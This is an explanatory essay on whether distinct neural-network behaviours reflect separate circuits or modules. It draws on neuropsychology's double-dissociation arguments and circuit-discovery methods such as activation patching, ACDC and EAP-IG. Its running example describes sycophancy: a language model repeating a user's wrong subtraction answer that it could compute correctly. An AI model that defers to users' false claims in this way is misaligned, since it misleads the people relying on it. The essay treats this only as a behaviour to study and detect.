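# Whether Distinct Behaviours in a Neural Network Indicate Separate Modules or Circuits

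## What do behaviour, mechanism, circuit and module mean in a neural network?

A neural network is a program whose outputs depend on a very large set of numbers, its weights. Training adjusts the weights step by step until the outputs come close to the desired ones. No programmer writes the procedure that the finished network follows or decides which part of it will do what. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover that procedure by examining and altering the network's internal computations, and they often ask how many separate procedures there are to recover. A language model, a network that predicts the next piece of a text, can add numbers, parse grammar, flatter a user and refuse a request. These behaviours may not each have their own machinery, and outputs alone rarely show whether they do.

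*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of why behaviour alone may not identify a mechanism. A user writes that 18 − 12 is 5 and asks the model for its own answer, and the model replies 5. Another user writes that 18 − 12 is 6, and the model replies 6. The paper calls the first reply sycophantic agreement and the second genuine agreement. It uses only problems that the model gets right under a neutral prompt, so ignorance can't explain the 5. In both cases, the model's answer matches the user's claim. Perhaps one mechanism repeats whatever number the user has proposed. Or perhaps the model works out the subtraction in both cases, and a second mechanism overrides the result when it differs from the user's number. Both accounts predict these replies. Vennemeyer and colleagues had to look inside the model to find a difference between the two cases.

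### The parts of a transformer

Most of today's chat assistants, and most of the networks that interpretability researchers study, are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. That list is the start of the residual stream, a running total that the network carries through its layers at every position in the text. Each layer has two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head computes how much weight to give to each earlier position, then adds a weighted mix of information from them. An MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. It expands the list into a much longer one, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and compresses the result again. The entries of the longer list are the block's neurons.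 The values these components take on a particular input are called activations. They change with the input, while the network's weights stay fixed.

Apart from some rescaling, a layer does nothing to the stream except add to it:

*stream after the layer = stream before it + outputs of the attention heads + output of the MLP block*

Whatever one component adds is therefore available to every later component, even many layers on. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, counted the parts of five small language models with roughly two to four billion weights each. The models had between 234 and 1,188 components, counting each attention head and each whole MLP block as one, and between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons.

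A single neuron often stands for more than one thing, so it is not the obvious unit to study. Researchers use "feature" for a pattern of activation that corresponds to some concept, such as the colour red or words of praise, and that influences what the model does. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network encodes more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction that runs across many neurons. Two neurons have room for only two directions at right angles, but they can fit three directions 120 degrees apart, with some interference. One neuron is then part of several features, and disabling it disturbs all of them. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), still classes superposition as a hypothesis. Neurons with several unrelated meanings are common, but they can also arise in networks that have enough neurons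 to give each feature its own.

### From behaviour to mechanism

Copying is a convenient example because it is simple. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts of the form A B C D … A B C, where each letter stands for a token and the correct continuation is D. The behaviour is the regularity that, on prompts of this form, the model outputs the token that came next the first time the sequence appeared.

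A behaviour is a pattern over a class of inputs that an observer chooses, usually by assembling a dataset. In one large branch of circuit research, as Barez and colleagues describe it, the dataset of queries defines the capability under study. The network's weights don't determine this choice. With the same weights, a researcher could split the copying prompts into those with common tokens and those with rare ones and count two behaviours, or merge them with prompts that call for copying whole paragraphs and count one. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), a paper on methods for finding circuits, notes that earlier studies used different definitions of a task. The claim that a network performs six tasks therefore depends on how someone chose the datasets, and cannot by itself be evidence about the network's parts.

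A capacity is what a system is able to do, whether or not it is doing it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account on which a system has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried", in quotation marks because a network may not literally try anything. The paper also distinguishes competence, which is having the capability, from performance, which is exercising it successfully. A model keeps its capacity to copy while it translates a poem in which nothing repeats, and each instance of copying is one act, or manifestation, of that capacity. In the case of the sycophantic 5, the model can subtract 12 from 18 but does not give the result on that occasion. A test of behaviour can therefore confirm that a capacity is present but, as Barez and colleagues point out, cannot verify that one is absent.

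A mechanism is the parts and interactions that produce a behaviour, together with the computation they carry out. The best-known candidate mechanism for copying is a pair of attention heads called an induction circuit. The earlier head records at each position the token just before it. The later head, working at the final C, attends to the position whose record is C, which is the D of the first run, and raises the probability of D. The same pair could in principle produce the sycophantic 5 if the user's message contains "18 − 12 = 5" and the model's reply begins by repeating "18 − 12 =".

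A model can show this behaviour without using this mechanism. Suppose a prompt contains Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday, Thursday and later Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday. A model could predict Thursday by matching the earlier run or by recalling the order of the week, and the output would be the same. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, identify this as a common reason for looking inside networks, because many algorithms can solve a given task and success does not reveal which one is running. They also think that interpretability researchers undervalue behaviour. It shows what needs explaining, and well-chosen unusual cases can distinguish between competing explanations. A prompt that repeats the days in a scrambled order would do so here, since a model that matches would predict the next day in the scrambled order, while one that relies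 on memory would predict the next day of the week.

*Mechanisms and natural kinds*, a paper in the philosophy of science, argues that convention unavoidably plays a part in deciding when two mechanisms are of the same type and where one ends and another begins. For example, the final step that turns the residual stream into a word could count as part of copying or as shared machinery, and whether copying and subtraction overlap depends on that choice.

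### Circuits, ablation and modules

To tie a mechanism to particular parts, researchers represent the network as a graph. The nodes are components or neurons, and an edge runs from each node to every later node that takes in its output. A circuit is a subgraph that reproduces a behaviour when the rest of the network is disabled; *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) adds that it should be the smallest such subgraph. Disabling a part is called ablation. The experimenter sets the part's activation to zero, to its average over many inputs, or to its value on some other input, and then records what the model can no longer do.

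To test a copying circuit, researchers would usually run the model on a normal prompt while replacing all activations outside the circuit with those from a corrupted prompt, in which a small change makes a different answer correct. The circuit is faithful if the model still outputs D, though faithfulness comes in degrees. It rises quickly as a circuit grows but reaches its full value only after many minor edges are included, so researchers commonly accept a circuit that is not quite fully faithful. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) finds that small, reasonable-looking changes to the ablation method can shift the score considerably. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore treat "circuit" as an operational term, meaning that what counts as the circuit depends on the search method. A copying circuit lists the heads and connections that suffice for the behaviour. Researchers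 have to add the interpretation that one head keeps a record and another matches against it, and two different subgraphs may carry out the same computation.

Ablation can also show that a circuit is necessary, if copying collapses when the experimenter knocks out the circuit and leaves the rest of the network running. Removing any sizeable piece of a network does some harm, so Li and Subramani compare the damage with that from removing a random set of the same size and the same mix of heads and MLP blocks. They also distinguish necessity from specificity, because a component may be critical for one task only because it is critical for every task. A module is a part, or set of parts, that serves one function and that an engineer can change or remove with little effect on other functions. If ablating the two copying heads also ruins subtraction and grammar, the heads are part of a copying circuit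 but are not a copying module.

This notion of a module is looser than the one most philosophers would think of first. In a 1983 book on the architecture of the mind, Jerry Fodor listed nine marks of a modular system, including speed, a restricted subject matter, automatic operation and characteristic patterns of breakdown. A modular system needs most of the nine to an appreciable degree, and the most important is informational encapsulation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) explains, an encapsulated system can draw only on its inputs and the information it holds itself. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines with arrowheads pointing in opposite directions look unequal even after the viewer has measured them, because the visual system cannot use what the viewer has learned. A transformer's design provides little encapsulation, since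 all its components share one stream. Training may give a head weights that ignore most of the stream, but researchers would have to demonstrate that it had.

The economist Herbert Simon looked instead at how strongly parts interact. He described a building with perfect outside insulation, good insulation between rooms, and poor partitions between the cubicles within each room. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, after some hours each room is nearly uniform but the rooms still differ, and after some days the whole building is at one temperature. Let *r*ᵢⱼ be the rate at which heat flows from cubicle *i* to cubicle *j* per degree of difference between them. If the cubicles are listed room by room, the large values in the matrix of *r*ᵢⱼ form square blocks along the diagonal, one for each room, and all other values are zero or small. Simon called such a system nearly decomposable,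 because each block behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run. By this criterion, modularity in a transformer, where nearly every component connects to every later one, is a matter of degree and depends on how strongly the parts influence one another after training.

Barrett and Kurzban's *Modularity in cognition* (2006) proposes a still weaker definition, replacing Fodor's criteria with functional specialisation alone. The philosopher Peter Carruthers also drops strict encapsulation, and with it the rule that two modules may not share parts. The definition above takes specialisation from this tradition and adds what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls functional dissociability, the possibility of damaging one system with little or no effect on others. It does not require speed or encapsulation, and a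 module's parts may be spread across many layers.

### How behaviours and mechanisms can match up

Behaviours can relate to the mechanisms behind them in four ways, and the two echoed answers about 18 − 12 could in principle illustrate any of them.

| Relation | What it would mean for the two echoes | What ablation would tend to show |
|---|---|---|
| Two behaviours, one mechanism | One set of parts copies the user's number, right or wrong | Disabling those parts harms both echoes |
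| Two behaviours, disjoint mechanisms | One set of parts subtracts, and a separate set defers to the user | Either echo can fail while the other survives |
| Two behaviours, partly shared mechanisms | Separate parts select the number, and common parts take in the question and produce the digit | Disabling the common parts harms both echoes; disabling the others harms one |
| One behaviour, several mechanisms | Copying and subtraction are each enough to produce the true echo | Disabling either one alone may change little |

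The fourth relation makes the others harder to identify. Suppose that copying produces both echoes in the intact model, and that subtraction takes over whenever copying is disabled. Ablating the copying parts would then remove the false echo but leave the true one, which is also the result we would expect if the two echoes had disjoint mechanisms. A network can have more or fewer mechanisms than behaviours.

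An argument from distinct behaviours to distinct parts has two steps. The first step is from distinct behaviours to distinct capacities. It can fail because one capacity may produce behaviours that look different. For example, a researcher may treat copying common tokens and copying rare tokens as separate behaviours when both come from a single capacity to copy. The evidence for this step can be largely behavioural, such as whether a model can have one ability without the other and whether both fail under the same conditions. The second step is from distinct capacities to distinct parts, and it can fail even when the capacities are clearly distinct. Subtracting and conjugating verbs are different abilities, but one MLP block may serve both, and under superposition one neuron may too. Only interventions on the network give direct evidence of whether two capacities share parts.

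Whether behaviours share a mechanism matters to anyone who wants to change a model. Li and Subramani warn that editing methods, which rewrite particular weight matrices to change a particular fact, may disturb other behaviours if many tasks depend on the same matrices. If the mechanisms are separate, an intervention can avoid these side effects but leave related behaviours unchanged. Vennemeyer and colleagues note, for example, that reducing agreement with false beliefs need not reduce flattery. Similarly, a detector for the internal signature of one behaviour will miss another that only looks similar from outside. Barez and colleagues caution that even a correct account of the mechanism does not guarantee control over the behaviour.

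The difference is easiest to see when we predict what a model will do. Suppose a tutoring model has agreed with its students on a thousand subtraction problems, all of which the students got right. It could have done this by subtracting or by copying the students' answers. The first time a student gets a problem wrong, the model will give the right answer if it subtracts but repeat the mistake if it copies.

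## If damage impairs one ability and spares another, are there two modules?

Long before anyone could ablate an attention head, neuropsychologists studied people with brain injuries. They used what each patient could and couldn't still do to infer which parts an uninjured mind must contain.

In a double dissociation, one lesion impairs ability A and spares B, and another impairs B and spares A. Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the idea in 1955, and it had an early success in memory research. The dominant theory in the 1960s was that information reaches long-term memory through short-term memory. A patient known as HM fitted this theory. After surgeons removed parts of the temporal lobes on both sides of his brain, he could still repeat six digits in order but couldn't commit new events to memory. Another patient, KF, did not fit it, because after a severe head injury he could recall only the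 first of two digits, yet his long-term learning was normal. Davies (2010) recounts in *Double Dissociation* that the psychologist Tim Shallice called KF's case theoretically impossible when he first heard of it. Together, HM and KF form a double dissociation between short-term memory and long-term learning.

### The argument and its premises

Neuropsychologists rely on some background assumptions to infer separate modules from two such patients. The argument is as follows, with the assumptions that Davies identifies included.

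1. The mind consists of somewhat independent components.
2. Damage can weaken or remove a component but cannot add one, and the undamaged components go on working as before.
3. Before their injuries, the patients had the same components in the same arrangement.
4. One patient performs A normally and B poorly, and the other performs B normally and A poorly.
5. So there is a component that B needs and A does not, and another that A needs and B does not.

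Artificial networks make part of this inference easier, because experimenters can damage identical copies of one trained network, and the remaining weights don't change unless they retrain it. But the assumption that components are independent is harder to grant, because researchers studying a language model often want to know whether it has modules at all, while neuropsychologists who accept the assumption are asking which modules there are.

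A double dissociation also supports a weaker conclusion than it may seem to, because two abilities can dissociate completely and still share almost all their machinery. Chater (2003), in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, imagines one person who is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, and another for whom the reverse is true. This doesn't show that people have separate systems for digesting prawns and peanuts. Nearly all the same machinery digests both foods, and a small chemical difference late in the process is enough to produce the pattern.

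### Why one lesion is not enough

A single dissociation, in which a lesion impairs B and spares A, is even weaker evidence for two modules, because B may be the harder task. The psychologist Karl Lashley found that rats had serious trouble with a complex maze after losing more than 15 per cent of the cortex, regardless of region, while a simpler maze habit survived losses of up to 50 per cent. A rat missing 30 per cent would therefore fail the complex maze and run the simpler one, although both draw on the same tissue. Neuropsychologists call such a result a resource artefact, meaning that both tasks depend on the same resource but one needs more of it.

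Teuber's second patient was meant to rule this out. Suppose one lesion leaves a network with a score of 90 on A and 40 on B, and another leaves it with 40 on A and 90 on B. Suppose also that both scores depend only on how much of a single resource survives the damage, and that neither score falls as that amount rises. The first lesion must then have left more of the resource than the second, because the score on A is higher, but also less, because the score on B is lower. That is impossible, so damage must vary in at least two ways.

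Patients have to be compared with each other on the same task. Davies uses an argument of Shallice's to explain why it isn't enough for each patient to score higher on a different task than on the other. Suppose that performance on task A withstands mild damage and then collapses, while performance on task B declines steadily. A mildly damaged patient might score 90 on A and 70 on B, and a severely damaged one 20 on A and 40 on B. The first does better on A and the second on B, but the mildly damaged patient outscores the other on both tasks, and a single resource explains all four scores.

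John Dunn and Kim Kirsner showed in 1988 that even the crossing scores rule out a single resource only if both tasks benefit from it. If one quantity helps A and hinders B, changing that quantity alone makes the scores cross. They proposed looking instead for a pattern they called a reversed association. Suppose a third lesion leaves a score of 30 on both tasks. The three lesions, in order of their scores on A, leave 30, 40 and 90 on A and 30, 90 and 40 on B, so the B scores rise and then fall. If both tasks depended only on the same quantity, each in a fixed direction, the B scores would only rise or only fall. Three lesions can therefore show that more than one quantity is involved, which the first two could not.

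More than one quantity is still not more than one module in the sense the argument needs. Take a network with two parts, let *x* and *y* be the damage to each on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose that

*score on A* = 100 − 10*x* − 60*y*

*score on B* = 100 − 60*x* − 10*y*

Destroying the first part (*x* = 1, *y* = 0) leaves 90 on A and 40 on B. Destroying the other leaves 40 on A and 90 on B. These are the crossing scores, yet both parts contribute to both tasks. Chater compares this to two athletes who each use the same hand for the javelin and the shot put, but with different patterns of pressure on the skin. They have blisters in different places, so one can no longer throw the javelin and the other can no longer put the shot.

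Different kinds of damage need not correspond to different parts of a network. McClelland and Lupyan, in *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, trained copies of a single three-layer network to produce English past tenses. An undamaged copy got every verb right. When they removed 80 per cent of the connections before training, the network scored 75 per cent on regular verbs and 22 per cent on exceptions such as "went". In another copy, they left the connections intact but erased the regular ending from 60 per cent of the examples, to imitate a child who often fails to hear the final sound of "liked". That copy scored 38 per cent on regular verbs and 97 per cent on exceptions. The two copies had opposite weaknesses because one had lost connections and the other had learned from altered examples. McClelland and Lupyan concede that a real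 hearing problem would also affect some exceptions, so the contrast in children would be less extreme.

The damaged and spared parts may not be discrete. Damage to the visual cortex can leave one patient blind 9 degrees from the centre of gaze and another blind 15 degrees from it, with each seeing normally where the other cannot. Shallice pointed out that this is a double dissociation within a continuous map, so it makes little sense to speak of a 9-degree module. A similar problem affects double dissociations between subspaces of a network's activations, because the boundaries depend on how a researcher divides the space.

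### Can a network without modules dissociate?

These examples still contain differences of place, wiring or training. Shallice thought that a network with properly distributed processing would not show a double dissociation. In a convincing counterexample, he held, no single neuron should have much influence on the output, and the experimenter should not need an elaborate procedure to choose which neurons to damage.

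Ganis and Chater (1991), in *Can Double Dissociation Uncover the Modularity of Cognitive Processes?*, built a network to meet both conditions. It draws loops and spirals by repeatedly applying one equation:

*x*ₙ₊₁ = λ*x*ₙ(1 − *x*ₙ₋₁)

Each new value depends on the two before it. When successive values are plotted against each other, they trace a spiral if λ is below 2 and a loop if λ is above 2. Ganis and Chater set λ to 1.95 for spirals and 2.05 for loops. They took a small network that computes the equation and replaced each unit with a group of units and each connection with a family of connections, so that only the averages mattered.

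A lesion that removes more excitatory than inhibitory connections weakens the feedback, which has the same effect as multiplying λ by a number below 1. Multiplying by 0.95 lowers the setting for loops from 2.05 to about 1.95, so the network draws a spiral when it should draw a loop, but it still draws spirals correctly. A lesion that strengthens the feedback by 5 per cent does the reverse, raising the setting for spirals from 1.95 to about 2.05 and turning them into loops. This is Dunn and Kirsner's case of a single quantity that helps one task and hinders the other.

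The demonstration shows that a double dissociation does not logically require modules. It is weaker evidence about trained networks, because Ganis and Chater designed the connections by hand and placed both tasks within 2.5 per cent of the critical value. They also suggested that a single shared setting is unlikely to explain two dissociable tasks if a person can do both at once, since their system cannot draw a loop and a spiral at the same time.

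Bullinaria and Chater (1993), in *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, studied networks that learn. One typical network had 8 input units, 16 hidden units (units between input and output) and 8 output units. Its main task was to copy a string of eight binary digits, but if the first four digits were all 1 or all 0, it had to flip the last three, so 11110010 became 11110101. The copying rule applied to 224 of the 256 possible strings, and this sub-rule applied to the other 32. Bullinaria and Chater then damaged the trained network in several ways and counted the errors.

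| Damage | Errors on rule strings | Errors on sub-rule strings |
|---|---|---|
| All weights rescaled together | 0.0% | 96.9% |
| One hidden unit removed | 0.9% | 50.0% |
| A different hidden unit removed | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| One input connection removed | 0.4% | 50.0% |
| A different input connection removed | 41.5% | 0.0% |

The two lesions produced a double dissociation, and the scores crossed. But each lesion removed just one connection, which shows how much a few connections mattered. The network had only about twice as many hidden units as the task required, and Bullinaria and Chater concluded that it was not fully distributed by Shallice's standard. The critical units also had no identifiable function, so labelling one the copying module and another the flipping module would be a mistake.

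In a later study (1995), the same two researchers found that these double dissociations disappeared as they made the networks larger. Bullinaria (2005) reviews that work in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* and attributes the result to how such networks learn. During training, items that follow a rule need similar weight changes, which add up, while exceptions need changes that partly cancel. The network therefore learns the regular items sooner and produces them with a wider margin. Damage shrinks all the margins, so the exceptions fail first. Removing hidden units, removing connections, shrinking every weight and adding random noise all gave this one-sided pattern.

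How large must a network be before this holds? Bullinaria suggests a check. An output unit adds up contributions *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on from the units that feed it, and the ratio

*C* = *c*ⱼ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + …)

gives the share that comes from unit *j*. If every such ratio is far below 1, losing one unit hardly changes the output. In a network with 100 hidden units very few ratios exceeded 1, but with 30 hidden units many did. He concludes that a simulation may need tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units, since otherwise individual units act as modules in their own right.

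Size does not completely settle the question, because Bullinaria later found an exception. He trained a network with 100 hidden units on 200 regular items and 20 irregular ones, and showed it the irregular items about 30 times as often, which made up for their irregularity. Removing hidden units and removing connections affected the two kinds of item at different rates, and for certain amounts of each kind of damage the scores crossed. This requires a delicate balance between frequency and regularity, but the balance need not be artificial, since irregular words in real languages tend to be frequent because speakers regularise or forget the rare ones.

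Random damage can also fail to reveal modules that exist. Bullinaria and Chater imagine a network of 400 units in which 100 serve only long multiplication, another 100 only long division, and the rest both. If the units of each module are scattered, a random lesion of 10 units leaves the division module untouched about one time in 18, and a lesion of 40 units about one time in 200,000. Large random lesions would therefore harm both abilities nearly every time, and an experimenter might wrongly conclude that the network had no modules. Ablating random sets of components in a language model carries the same risk.

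### One reading network with opposite deficits

The best-known simulation concerns deep dyslexia, a reading disorder in which people make errors of meaning, such as reading "forest" as "tree". Two patients, CAV and PW, each did better than the other on one kind of word. CAV could read 55 per cent of abstract words and 36 per cent of concrete ones, while PW could read 13 per cent of abstract words and 67 per cent of concrete ones.

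Plaut and Shallice (1993), in *Deep dyslexia*, built a network that reads words aloud by mapping spelling to meaning and meaning to sound. Its 32 spelling units feed 10 hidden units, which feed 98 units for features of meaning. These meaning units feed another 10 hidden units, which feed 61 units for sounds. The meaning units also exchange signals with 10 clean-up units, which pull a roughly correct pattern towards the meaning of a known word. The network learned 40 words, and they gave the concrete words more features of meaning than the abstract ones.

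*Double dissociation without modularity* (Plaut, 1995) examined the lesions of this network in detail. Removing connections from the spelling units to the hidden units mainly harmed abstract words, while removing connections to the clean-up units mainly harmed concrete words. A concrete word has many features that support one another, so the clean-up units can do much to restore its meaning. An abstract word has few such features and depends more on the direct path from spelling. Every word uses both routes, as every task did in the equations for *x* and *y*, and no part of the network is reserved for either category.

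Bullinaria accepts the result but denies that it conflicts with his own. He asked whether double dissociation can arise within a fully distributed system. A case is valid only if the scores cross in a way that no single resource explains, the network is large enough that individual units matter little, and the experimenter controls for frequency and similar factors. Plaut damaged two places that contribute to the two kinds of word in different degrees, so Bullinaria finds it unsurprising that the deficits differ. He thinks the only real disagreement is whether to call those places modules, and he suggests that researchers might do better to avoid the word.

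This reply successfully defends Bullinaria's claim about distributed networks, but Plaut's main point still holds, because a neuropsychologist who inferred separate modules for concrete and abstract words would still be wrong. The link between the place of damage and the deficit is also less neat than Bullinaria's account implies. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024) point out in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* that random damage to either place in Plaut's simulations could produce either deficit, although one was more common in each.

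To see whether this depended on the design, Malharin and colleagues trained a simpler network with no hidden layer. Its 51 letter units connect directly to 113 meaning units, which also connect to one another. They trained ten versions on 60 concrete and 20 abstract words and made ten copies of each. They treated each of the 100 networks as a patient and randomly removed between 10 and 80 per cent of one set of connections. Damage to the connections between letter and meaning units usually impaired performance on abstract words more, but at every level of damage some networks were more impaired on concrete words. Damage to the connections among meaning units impaired performance on concrete words more in all but a few borderline cases.

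Malharin and colleagues count a network as having a selective deficit if its error is larger for one category, even if the difference is not statistically significant. Some of the opposite deficits may therefore just be the extremes of random variation, as Juola and Plunkett (2000) suggested of their own single-mechanism network in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*. Inferences from two unusual patients carry the same risk, since the patients researchers choose to write about are often those with the most extreme scores. The one-sided effect of damage among the meaning units is harder to attribute to chance and suggests that even this simple network developed some division of labour.

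### Two ways to read the evidence

The psychologist Saul Sternberg proposed a criterion that makes this division of labour easier to describe. He counts two processes as distinct modules if they are separately modifiable, meaning that one change affects only the first and another affects only the second. This resembles a double dissociation, but it applies to the processes within a task rather than to whole tasks. Suppose people have to press a different button for each digit they see. If blurring the digit slows only their recognition of it, and rearranging the buttons slows only their choice of button, recognition and choice are separately modifiable even though both belong to one task.

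In the reading network, reading concrete words and reading abstract words fail the criterion, because each lesion typically harms both, though it harms one more than the other. The direct path and the clean-up process can pass it. An experimenter could measure the direct path by the pattern of meaning it produces before the clean-up units act. Cutting the clean-up connections would not change that pattern. To measure clean-up, the experimenter could supply a slightly wrong meaning and record whether the network corrects it. Cutting the spelling connections would not affect the result. So a neuropsychologist who inferred from the two deficits that one module reads concrete words and another reads abstract words would be right that there are two modules but wrong about what each one does.

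The criterion requires measures of the processes themselves. These are hard to obtain for a brain, but in an artificial network the experimenter can record any activation. This can make the test too easy to pass, because almost any two sets of connections will seem separately modifiable if each is measured in isolation. The measures therefore have to capture something that the network does when it reads.

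Davies asks how a double dissociation could support a theory, given that it never entails one. His answer is inference to the best explanation. Researchers compare the available theories by how probable each is given all the evidence and by how well it explains the data, and a double dissociation changes how the theories compare. He argues that the simulations add rival explanations that researchers now have to consider, but do not refute the method of cognitive neuropsychologists, who never relied on a special rule for inferring modules from dissociations.

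The reading deficits have at least three candidate explanations. The first, a single resource that helps both kinds of word, is ruled out because CAV's and PW's scores cross. Separate modules for concrete and abstract words would explain the crossing, but so would shared parts that the two kinds of word use unequally. With only the four scores, a researcher could reasonably prefer separate modules as the simpler account. An abstract word with unusually many features of meaning could distinguish these two explanations. If each category has its own module, the word should be lost along with other abstract words. If the number of features matters instead, it should survive or fail with the concrete ones. The simulated network doesn't need this test, because its wiring already shows that all words use the same parts.

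Evidence from damage can therefore count strongly against particular theories even when it can't establish a general one. Chater, who helped to build two of the counterexamples, thinks a single dissociation may be enough if a whole class of models cannot reproduce it. Reading provides an example. A patient known as KT could read all regular and invented words but only 47 per cent of irregular ones. Networks with a single route from spelling to sound reproduce this pattern when damaged, including the kinds of error. Another patient, WB, could read 90 per cent of real words but not even the simplest invented ones. The single-route networks that Bullinaria reviews could not reproduce WB's deficit, however he and his colleagues damaged them.

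## How do researchers find the circuits behind two behaviours and compare them?

Researchers who study a language model can choose which part to disturb, while neuropsychologists have to work with whatever damage an injury has caused. Most methods for finding circuits disturb a part by replacing its activation with the one it has on another prompt. To compare two behaviours, researchers usually find a circuit for each and then check how much the circuits overlap.

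A standard example is indirect object identification, or IOI. The prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" should continue with "Mary", the name that appears only once. Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied this task in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), using GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The model gave the correct name a higher probability than the repeated one on 99.3 per cent of 100,000 such prompts.

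### Paired prompts and patching

Researchers start by pairing each normal prompt with a corrupted one that lacks the information needed for the answer. For example, *Have Faith in Faithfulness* replaces the second "John" with a third name, such as "Sally". Mary and John then appear once each, so the prompt gives little basis for predicting one over the other.

Researchers also need a measure of how well the model does the task. For IOI, they usually take the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A logit is the score the model gives a possible next token before it turns the scores into probabilities. The average difference in GPT-2 small was 3.56. A difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

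The choice of corrupted prompt partly defines the task. Both prompts in a pair call for a name, so the parts that lead the model to produce a name at all behave similarly on both. The search therefore misses them and finds only the parts that determine whether the name is Mary or John. To include the others, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* recommends setting activations to zero instead.

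Next, researchers run the model on both prompts and store every activation. They then run it again on one prompt, replacing one part's activation with its stored value from the other prompt. This is called activation patching, and Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish two directions. Noising puts a corrupted activation into a normal run to test whether the part is necessary. Denoising puts a normal activation into a corrupted run to test whether the part is sufficient. The two tests can give different results. If either of two heads can supply "Mary" alone, noising one of them changes nothing, but denoising one of them restores the answer.

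GPT-2 small has this kind of redundancy. Wang and colleagues identified "name mover" heads, which copy the right name to the end of the sentence. When they disabled all of these heads, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads copied the name instead.

### Scoring the connections

GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, and patching each one takes a separate run. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). ACDC starts at the output and works back towards the input. At each component, it replaces the activation on each incoming edge, one at a time, with its corrupted value and measures how much further the model's predictions move from those of the intact model. If the increase is below a chosen threshold, the edge stays corrupted for the rest of the search.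 Otherwise, ACDC restores it.

Conmy and colleagues also tried ACDC on a task called Greater-Than, in which the model has to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which researchers had already found by hand. ACDC measures the real effects of patching, but it tests each edge only once, so if two edges carry the same information, it can discard the first one it tests and then has to keep the other.

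Edge attribution patching (EAP) is much faster, because it estimates the effects instead of measuring them. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, score each edge as follows:

*estimated effect* = (corrupted activation − normal activation) × slope of the measure at the normal activation

An activation is a list of numbers, so the method multiplies entry by entry and adds up the results. It needs only two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the calculation that training also uses to find slopes. The method is approximate because it treats the measure as a straight-line function of each activation. On a task of completing a computer program's documentation, the estimates accounted for only 27 per cent of the variation in the true effects.

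EAP's straight-line estimate can miss an edge that affects the output. Suppose an activation is 2 on the normal prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The logit difference rises steadily from 0 to 4 as the activation goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 4. Patching in the corrupted activation would lower the logit difference by 4, but EAP gives the edge a score of zero because the slope at 2 is zero.

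*Have Faith in Faithfulness* addresses this with EAP-IG, a method that uses integrated gradients. It runs the model on several blends of the two prompts and averages the slopes. If the activation changes evenly with the blend, five steps would give slopes at activations of 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. These slopes are 4, 4, 0, 0 and 0, which average 1.6, so the estimated drop is 2 × 1.6 = 3.2. That is much closer to the true drop of 4, and more steps would bring it closer still. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) instead proposes a second-order correction, which accounts for curvature as well as slope.

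EAP and EAP-IG both score each edge as if the others stayed normal, although the final circuit has to work with most of them corrupted. How much this matters seems to depend on the task. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on four tasks, and EAP-IG did best on average. But when Bayat Makou and colleagues tried EAP-IG on their copying task, its circuits in the larger models recovered only 2 to 15 per cent of the full model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79 to 99 per cent.

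### Testing what remains

Once every edge has a score, researchers keep those with the largest effects. Many use absolute values, so as to include parts that work against the right answer, such as two heads in GPT-2 small that lower the logit of whichever name they attend to. They then calculate the circuit's faithfulness on new prompts:

*faithfulness* = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*G*) − *m*(∅))

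Here *m* is the chosen measure, such as the average logit difference. *m*(*G*) is its value for the whole network, *m*(*C*) is its value when only the circuit has normal activations, and *m*(∅) is its value when every component has corrupted activations. A score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the network, and 0 means that it does no better than an empty circuit. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) point out in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* that the score can exceed 1 if the circuit outperforms the network and fall below 0 if it does worse than an empty circuit.

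Suppose the network has a logit difference of 3.5 and the circuit 2.8. If the corrupted prompts use a third name, *m*(∅) is about 0 and faithfulness is 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8. If the prompts instead have Mary giving John the apple, *m*(∅) is about −3.5, and a circuit that still reached 2.8 would score 6.3 / 7 = 0.9. Scores for two behaviours are therefore hard to compare unless researchers corrupt the prompts in similar ways.

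Wang and colleagues found an IOI circuit of 26 heads. Some heads detect that John appears twice, others steer attention away from John, and the name movers copy the remaining name. The circuit kept 87 per cent of the network's logit difference on average, but the figure varied widely between prompts. When *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* scored prompts one by one, the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points.

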